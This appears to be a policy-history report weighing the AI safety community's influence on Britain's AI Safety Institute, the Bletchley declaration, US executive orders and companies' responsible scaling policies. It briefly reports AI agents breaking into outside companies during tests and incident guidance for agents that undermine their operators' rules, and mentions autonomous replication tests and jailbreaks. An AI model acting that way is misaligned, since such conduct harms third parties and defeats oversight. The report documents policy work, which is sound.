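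Clarke also traced ties among the staff and advisers. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's two researchers, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and one of his doctoral students had advised the technology department since April. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that Tallinn's fund supports, was arranging to lend the department its head of AI policy one day a week in the run-up to the summit. Matt Clifford, an adviser on the taskforce and Sunak's representative for the summit, told an effective altruism conference in London in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. A spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core movement, and the government denied that effective altruism was steering its policy.

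Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalism nonprofit The Citizens, covers some of the same people but gives as much attention to company money. Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First. Mila, the Canadian institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, had taken about $10 million from Google since 2016. Krueger had received around $2.3 million from effective altruist groups, according to the investigation, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The department did not answer questions about how it handled these interests.

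These reports show who knew and funded whom, but they are weaker evidence of who changed whose mind. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risk from AI, so any government that wanted experts on that subject in 2023 would have ended up with their grantees, whatever its reasons. The Google money is even weaker evidence about Bengio, whose warnings concerned the kind of system Google was trying to build.

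Most of the ties also date from after the decision they are supposed to explain. Hogarth became chair eleven days after the government announced the summit, and the partnerships date from September. These people could have shaped what the taskforce did and what the summit discussed, but their appointments can't be why either existed. Only a few known channels of influence date from early enough to have affected the decision: Clifford's advice from late April, the doctoral student in the department, and a widely read article about the race to build "God-like AI" that Hogarth wrote for the Financial Times in April. They make community influence possible but are far from proving it.

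### Persuasion, lobbying or leadership?

The safety community may have persuaded ministers, the leading AI companies may have persuaded them, or Sunak may have seen a chance for Britain to lead after ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. If any one of these were the full explanation, the record should look roughly as follows.

| | Safety community | AI companies | British leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
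| Focus | Loss of control, engineered pandemics and other catastrophes | Future risks, handled by voluntary agreement | Whatever subject would draw other governments |
| Staff | People from safety nonprofits | Company researchers and investors | Famous names with direct access to the prime minister |
| Budget | New money for safety research | No particular amount | A large sum to announce |
| Guests | Safety groups, and China because the risk is global | Company heads and few critics | As many governments and celebrities as possible |

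The AI safety community can't take credit for the taskforce's £100 million or its unusual freedom. The government promised the money in April, when the taskforce's main purposes were growth and national capability. It had already modelled the taskforce on the unit that bought Covid vaccines and had it report directly to the prime minister and technology secretary. At most, the community can take credit for changing what the money was for. That would still be a large contribution, because TIME puts the institute's funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart.

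A focus on frontier models fits all three explanations. Safety researchers worry most about the strongest models, companies that build them prefer to talk about future dangers than present ones, and a prime minister looking for a role would like a subject that no other government had claimed. Clarke reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience briefed Downing Street on a July paper about regulating such models. Its staff had written the paper with people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. But officials were already calling the three companies "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, so the briefing did not introduce them to the term. The paper explored licences for the most powerful models, an idea that ministers did not adopt.

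The companies' influence is clearest in what happened to the promise of access. After June, British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which would let someone run or copy it. The companies refused to consider it. Officials found they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately conceded that they should never have made it, according to TIME. They concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than getting the weights. The government was probably not acting on the companies' instructions, since it began by asking for their most valuable property, but it gave way quickly once they objected.

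Everything at Bletchley was voluntary, which suited the companies, but this is weak evidence of lobbying. Sunak's ministers had already chosen to avoid new laws in the March white paper, two months before he met the three executives.

Staffing fits the community's story about as well as the companies' story. The taskforce chose safety nonprofits as partners, but its successor hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. Its advisers also included national security figures, whom neither story would predict. Hogarth had invested in both Anthropic and Conjecture, a safety company, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

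The guest list most suggests that Britain wanted a historic event. China, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia all signed the declaration, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were heading to Bletchley. But the summit also had a smaller session on testing models, and the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU, without China. Anyone who thinks that only worldwide cooperation can prevent a catastrophe would want China included, but security officials and American companies would have had obvious reasons not to.

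Sunak openly wanted Britain to lead on AI regulation. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he planned to tell London's technology leaders that Britain should be its "intellectual" and "geographical" home. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) connected the plan to his struggle to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit. This ambition explains why he would host a summit better than why he chose AI safety as its subject. A prime minister who wanted only prestige could have held a summit on AI in medicine, or on growth, which would have upset fewer people.

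The officials who built the institute had another motive that none of the three explanations quite covers. They told TIME that democracies need the technical ability to examine advanced AI if they want to influence decisions about it. That reasoning would apply to any government that expected AI to be important, even one with no view on extinction.

### What the governments signed

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses two vocabularies for different purposes. It starts with AI in everyday life, including housing, jobs, health and justice. The signatories recognise that a list of matters "needs to be addressed", including human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy. They also mention manipulated and deceptive content, and call all these issues critically important and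 urgent.

The next paragraph, on frontier models, covers deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories say they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The paragraph also contains the declaration's strongest sentence, which refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", though Sunak had used "extinction" six days earlier.

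The signatories list the everyday harms of AI in full, but their work programme is about frontier risks. On bias and privacy, they welcome the efforts of others and recognise that something has to be done. On frontier risk, they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and they set an agenda of building shared scientific evidence and developing risk-based policies. They also promise to support an international research network on frontier safety and look forward to meeting again in 2024. They place "a particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of powerful models and call for safety testing.

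The first vocabulary can be explained without the safety community's influence. Transparency and explainability, fairness and accountability were among the five principles in the March white paper, and the declaration's call for a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach uses the same language. The sentences on alignment, control and evaluations are new by comparison and typical of the safety community's writing, but the companies use the same terms, so the wording alone is weak evidence of the community's influence.

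The declaration also leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. It does not require any signatory to test a model or stop a company from releasing one. That helps to explain why both the United States and China signed a text that mentions catastrophic harm, and a skeptic could reasonably say that the AI safety community influenced only the declaration's wording.

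### The complaint about other harms

Many researchers and civil society groups thought the government was focusing on the wrong things. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Politico that this focus was a dangerous distraction from discussions about regulating AI, including its present harms. Jack Stilgoe, who helped to lead policy at a publicly funded programme called Responsible AI, said that alignment "offers a false solution to an imaginary problem". The AI Now Institute later argued that in 2023 existential worries had often eclipsed the material harms of corporate AI and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the Academy of Medical Sciences and three other national academies, was milder, asking for attention to both immediate effects and existential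 risk.

The complaint about attention seems fair. The summit's stated purpose, in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to find the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, and ministers' time is limited. The institute's remit included bias and misinformation, and the institute promised to work closely with the Turing Institute. But TIME's description of its testing in early 2025 is mostly about weapons, hacking, autonomous behaviour, manipulation and the removal of safeguards.

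It is harder to show that the focus on frontier AI prevented laws or spending on present harms. Before ministers became interested in catastrophic risks, they planned to leave bias and privacy to existing regulators without new powers, and to spend the taskforce's money on computing infrastructure and public service procurement. Safety testing therefore took money mostly from industrial policy. The critics would need to show that pressure for stronger rules on present harms was close to succeeding in early 2023, and the white paper suggests that it was not. The critics may be right that the summit made such rules less likely afterwards, because ministers could point to it when accused of doing nothing.

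If the critics are right that the safety agenda crowded out their own, that strengthens the case that the safety community had influence, because someone had to push that agenda for it to displace theirs.

### How much of this the community caused

Existential risk think tanks had been petitioning the British government for years before 2023, according to Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He told Politico he wasn't sure they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse", he said. Belfield is a member of the effective altruism movement and had every reason to claim a victory, so his modesty is some evidence that the community's arguments were not enough until ChatGPT gave ministers a reason to listen. But ChatGPT reached every government at about the same time, so it doesn't explain why Britain was the first country to reach an agreement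 on early access with the leading companies. Britain had a prime minister looking for a role, DeepMind's headquarters, and a cluster of existential risk groups in Oxford, Cambridge and London. It is difficult to say how much difference any one of these would have made without the others.

The community probably deserves little credit for the existence of a British AI body. The taskforce already had its funding and reporting line in April, and without the community Sunak would most likely have kept it as a unit for building and adopting AI, with some work on reliability. The community's credit for the summit is harder to judge. The May statement came from a community nonprofit, and the government cited it in its own justification, but much of its influence came from the signatures of company heads and famous scientists. This is only a guess, but Britain would have hosted some international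 meeting on AI within a year or two anyway, with more about growth and regulation and less about catastrophe. That would give the community some credit for the summit's timing and a larger share of the credit for its subject.

The institute's design owes more to the community. Intelligence agencies would eventually have wanted tests for bioweapons and hacking, but an ordinary ministry would have been much less likely to come up with tests of whether a model might escape its creators' control. Most of the people who had been worrying about that question for a decade, at nonprofits or at the labs, belonged to the community.

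The technical staffing shows the same influence, though not only through the ties that Clarke and Byline Times found. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors and later its chief scientist. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he thought technical safety was progressing too slowly and that governments had a large part to play in coordinating developers. He expected to give up safety research to advise on policy, but later decided he had underrated how much good research could happen outside the companies. He plans to start an alignment nonprofit. He probably counts as a member of the AI safety community, although DeepMind had been paying his salary.

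Without recruits like Irving, the government could still have used its £100 million to hire machine learning engineers, but it would have had more trouble finding people who already knew how to test for dangers that had not yet appeared and who wanted to do it for a government. Supplying such people is probably the community's clearest contribution in Britain. The institute's access to models before release came from the companies, which had agreed to the testing but had no legal obligation to continue it.

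## Did other governments follow the safety community, and what lasted?

Most of the safety community's known ties to British officials date from after the government had decided to act, while many of its known ties to officials in Washington date from before the US government had decided to.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training run, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. No known model had passed that threshold at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Much of the rest of the order concerned discrimination, privacy, workers and the recruitment of foreign experts.

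On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in London, six days after Sunak announced Britain's. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety, despite reports that some NIST staff objected to his ties to effective altruism. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

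### Fellows and grants in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

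Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing Horizon's fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and did not test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed a range of views. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said he made his own decisions, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his plan to license AI companies.

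RAND's part is better documented. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the email and said the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony there had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

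These contacts pass the hoop test, since people from the community reached the right offices in time. But Congress never enacted a licensing law. Sam Altman had also urged Congress to adopt licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an unexpected opponent who said they looked like "picking winners". The lack of legislation after 2023 suggests that having fellows in the right offices was not enough to get it passed.

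The executive order is a better candidate. A later Politico article, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that RAND "played a crucial role in drafting" it. Hiday's denial came before the order, so it addresses the charge of bias, not this claim. But RAND's access did not depend on the grants, because Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had both worked in Biden's White House. The same White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, told Politico that the fear of catastrophe was "speculative science fiction".

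Biden would therefore probably have signed an AI order covering discrimination, privacy and jobs even without the safety community. The reporting duty for very large models and the special threshold for biology look much more like the community's work, though national security officials could have asked for both. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, credited it with building a policy network when AI risk "wasn't on anyone's radar". It is fair to say the community was ready, but that doesn't show how much of the order would have been missing without it.

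### Institutes that grew out of something else

Singapore's government started before any of this, launching AI Verify in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. AI Verify is a toolkit for companies to test their own systems against principles such as fairness, explainability and robustness, and it was meant to make businesses and their customers trust AI. In 2023 the government set up a foundation to develop the toolkit, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the members. It did not have an AI safety institute until 2024, when it gave that role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

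Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an agency that promotes information technology. It had spent much of the previous year leading the G7's work on rules for generative AI, known as the Hiroshima process. France set up its institute in January 2025 by linking existing bodies under the secretariat that coordinates national defence. These were its cybersecurity agency, the computing institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a team of digital regulation experts. The EU's counterpart is the AI Office, which exists to enforce a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021.

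So governments with less input from the safety community built bodies to reassure customers, help industry, protect networks or enforce legislation. None of these aims requires asking whether a model might escape human control. As in Britain, the community's influence shows more in what an institute tests for than in the fact that the institute exists.

The comparison is imperfect because Singapore's work of 2022 is the only example that Bletchley could not have influenced. Most of the later institutes adopted Britain's label, and their governments joined an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Membership exposed them to the British and American testing agenda. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference to set research priorities for AI safety, with Yoshua Bengio among the participants. If the community influenced Britain, it deserves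 some indirect credit for what Britain's imitators did next, but less at each step because each government also had its own reasons.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. Sixteen companies made commitments about their own frontier models. Ministers from a larger group of countries, not including China, signed a separate statement that listed "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies itself, obtains resources and adjusts to obstacles, as one way a model might evade human oversight.

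Christiano's Alignment Research Center had made that phrase familiar in 2023 by testing whether language models could do such things. Its appearance is about the strongest evidence of the safety community's influence in the summit texts, since a trade ministry or a privacy regulator is very unlikely to have come up with it. Ministers may have got the phrase from the leading companies, which were also using it by 2024, but it started in the community.

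The wording did not last. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. About sixty countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had set up the first safety institutes, declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The British government wanted the statement to be clearer about global governance and to include more on threats to national security.

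India's summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "Impact" in its title. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI, skills and development. More governments endorsed it than had signed at Bletchley, probably because they had to agree to less on safety, the hardest subject.

One product of Bletchley, the International AI Safety Report, kept to the original subject of safety. Governments at the summit commissioned it as a review of the science, with Bengio as chair, and Britain's institute provided the staff to run it. An interim version came out before the Seoul meeting, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each full edition, and some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel.

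The report covers deliberate misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society such as unemployment and lost privacy. It notes that experts disagree about loss of control. The safety community can still claim much of the credit for the report, because a summit about growth would hardly have commissioned one on the dangers of general-purpose AI. But the report probably survived partly because it isn't binding, so governments that dislike its findings can ignore it.

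### What survived a change of government

Britain's institute continued after Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Three days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, the part of its remit that AI ethics researchers had cared about most. They kept its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and in 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

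In the United States, Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty had existed for less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule but had not finished it. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

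The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also outlasted the renaming, and in September 2025 both companies described security flaws that the centre's staff helped them find. A partnership with the data company Scale AI, announced in February 2025, took longer to produce a result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

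### The American institute in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and removed him almost at once. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that Burns was removed after four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The department said officials had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still being brought on board, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director then took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

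Meanwhile the White House had taken up testing. Trump's order of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026), a law firm's client note, called the order a notable shift for an administration that had preferred a nearly hands-off approach.

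The centre stopped publishing its model evaluations at about the same time. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from the online news tracker The Standing, reported that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had ordered the halt until the new system was in place. The order is thinly sourced, but there is better evidence that publication stopped, since Khanna asked about it in August and the Associated Press confirmed it in November.

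In July the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside companies during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. A few weeks later the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September CBS News reported that the administration had still not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later that month Trump persuaded six large companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

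In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend policy. The force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and breach reporting, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force soon told AI companies to report incidents.

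The centre did contribute to the response by writing ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency for incidents during training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. They cover agents that undermine their operators' rules without being instructed to. The practices range from watching for unexpected activity to confirming containment before the agents resume work. The safety community had worried about such behaviour for years, but the agencies wrote their advice after real agents had misbehaved and adapted most of it from ordinary cybersecurity practice.

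At the same time the centre was losing its independence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year. Some critics feared that politics would affect its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it money and influence.

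The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres check the assessments.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates for the accord, which is not enforceable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main dates: each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

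### Does durability point to other causes?

The Trump administration is the closest thing to an experiment on what an American government does when it rejects the safety community. It revoked the reporting duty, removed "safety" from the institute's name and, within days, got rid of a director who came from Anthropic. Less than seventeen months after revoking the duty, it set up government testing of frontier models before release. If people who dislike the community's arguments want such testing anyway, those arguments can't have been necessary for it.

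What they built is classified, limited to hacking, and run by an intelligence agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced a bill in November to make reviews compulsory. Under the bill, the NSA would check whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The sponsors justify it on national security grounds, and loss of control is not among the listed risks.

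The experiment is flawed because the community's earlier work was still in place. American officials had been testing models since 2024, and the companies were used to handing them over. Without that practice, the June order might have taken longer or gone worse. On this reading, the community deserves some credit for making American testing start earlier, by at most the 31 months between Harris's announcement and Trump's order. The benefit of starting earlier depends on whether the models of 2024 were dangerous enough to need testing. Most probably weren't, in which case the main benefit was the practice that officials and companies gained.

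National security alone explains Britain less well, because ministers from two parties have paid for research into making future models share human intentions. This suggests the community's ideas lasted there because the institute had hired people who held them.

A reversed measure earns less credit because its benefit stops. If Biden's reporting duty was worth 20 units a year, another made-up figure, it produced at most 25 units before Trump revoked it, compared with 200 if it had lasted ten years. Anything it left behind, such as trained staff, should be added to that total. If the community's reputation helped provoke the reversal, whatever a less partisan version would have achieved should be subtracted from the community's credit. Burns's removal may be a sign of such harm, although a quarrel with Anthropic is not quite the same as hostility to AI safety.

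Whether a measure was reversed is also evidence about what caused it. A measure that falls as soon as its sponsors leave office probably depended on them, while one that their opponents rebuild probably did not. So the community may have a better claim to have caused the measures that were reversed, which did less good. Even that claim is uncertain for Biden's order, because other groups also lost their access when he left, and Trump revoked the provisions on discrimination along with those on catastrophe.

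## Who is responsible for the developers' frontier safety policies?

The AI safety community's part in the developers' frontier safety policies is better documented than its part in anything governments did. The founding text is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023), which METR, then called ARC Evals, published on 26 September 2023. In the acknowledgements, the group credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about why he wanted Anthropic to change its policy, that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

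Anthropic published its policy a week before METR publicly explained the idea, so the dates alone can't show who thought of it. METR wrote that it had been consulting with several parties, which suggests that they were already exchanging drafts. Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy's first two and a half years does not mention METR. But METR's 2023 acknowledgements are close to the direct evidence that is missing for Britain's institute, because METR wrote them before the policies had achieved anything worth claiming credit for.

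If Anthropic's founders belonged to the AI safety community in 2023, then one part of the community wrote the plan and another carried it out, so it matters little who came first.

### How such a policy works

METR wanted a rule that people could accept without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Someone who favoured a moratorium and someone who thought it too early to worry could both agree that a company should stop if its tests found a dangerous capability, and otherwise carry on. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. It described the policies as a first step that worried companies could take on their own, and as practice for later rules.

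Anthropic's policy, in the version that applied until February 2026, had four main working parts.

- A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the current precautions became inadequate. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
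- Evaluations test how close a model is to the threshold. According to *The current state of RSPs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic was to run them at least every six months. It would compare what an attacker could do with the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023.
- Required safeguards are the precautions that a company must have in place once a model may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic grouped them into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For the weapons threshold, it required ASL-3, which had one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights.
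- An escape clause sets out when the company may carry on without those safeguards.

If tests showed that a model might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to put the safeguards in place, even without proof that the model was dangerous. Until it had done so, it had to restrict the model's release or pause training.

The escape clause dealt with the possibility that careful companies would stop while careless ones overtook them. Under METR's suggested wording, a company could continue only if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

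Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that Anthropic's clause started out narrow and became broader. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

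### How three policies became twelve

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy, and claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That is right for OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took until May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Both companies also employed people from the safety community, and Christiano had worked at OpenAI, so the idea could have reached them without Anthropic's example.

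METR first compared these policies in August 2024, when it studied three. By its revised comparison in December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), there were twelve. Williams and Freund also count twelve, including Anthropic's.

Most of the growth in the number of policies came after the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies that month. The promise to governments therefore explains the timing better than admiration for Anthropic does.

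When METR updated its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the twenty signatories had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

But METR and Anthropic had come up with the kind of policy that governments asked companies for in Seoul. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was already discussing responsible scaling in 2023, in a speech that METR cited. Governments spread the idea, but without it they would have had to ask the companies for something else.

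### What the other companies wrote

If the community's ideas had spread only through the people it placed in companies, they should be missing from the policies of companies that employ few of those people. Anthropic employs many. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, listed from memory 30 people there who had worked on safety full-time before joining, and expected to be wrong about two or so. The number would almost certainly be much lower at Amazon or Naver, though nobody seems to have published a count for either. The table gives METR's findings from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

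| Company | Dangers covered | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
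| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Biological weapons; hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; hacking; automated AI research | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Hacking; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
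| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Hacking; CBRN weapons; manipulation; discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discrimination; insecure code | No | No | No |

Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its policy covers what a corporate buyer would be likely to ask about. METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting anything. Cohere's policy and IBM's summary of its existing practices give a fair idea of what customers and summit promises would have produced if nobody had been promoting RSPs.

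The best evidence that the AI safety community influenced the content of these policies is that its ideas reached companies where it had hardly any staff. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a policy on loss of control, and Amazon has one on the automation of AI research. Customer demand does not explain either policy, and the community worried about both risks long before they were a commercial problem for anyone. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so Amazon and Microsoft each had an existing policy to draw on when they needed to write their own.

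Some of the policies are looser copies than they look in the table. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched what rivals already offered might never reach them. OpenAI measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's latest release does not change the baseline.

The timing of the policies is consistent with developers wanting to head off regulation. Karnofsky notes that the first policies appeared when the prospects for strict AI laws were roughly at their peak, a few months after Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton first spoke out. Anthropic loosened its policy after those prospects had faded. METR's readers worried early on that people would treat such policies as a substitute for laws, and within a month METR reworded its page to say that it did not intend them that way.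 The timing is only weak evidence, though, because a company that sincerely wanted laws but stopped expecting them might have acted the same way. Williams and Freund do think that Anthropic has pushed for regulation less than its own reasoning requires.

The policies' design relied on companies' concern for their reputations, so it's odd to treat that concern as a rival explanation to the community's influence. Karnofsky expected companies to work hard on safeguards because missing a public target would embarrass them. The community supplied the target, and the companies' concern for their image gave them a reason to meet it.

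Governments would probably have collected voluntary promises from developers even without the community. The White House had done so before METR's post, and one of those promises, to test models for self-replication, already overlapped with ARC Evals' research. But without the community, the resulting documents would have looked more like IBM's or Cohere's. A company might have promised to test its models, but it would have been much less likely to name a capability at which it would stop.

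### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that a frontier safety policy changes a company's behaviour comes from Karnofsky, who has a stake in nearly every part of the answer. He is married to Anthropic's president, helped design the policies, has worked at the company mainly on the RSP, and led the writing of version 3.0. The successes he reports make the original idea look good, and the failures justify his rewrite. However, he also volunteers doubts that support neither the original idea nor the rewrite, and he describes events in enough detail for colleagues to contradict him.

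His main success story concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something very much like the RSP. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

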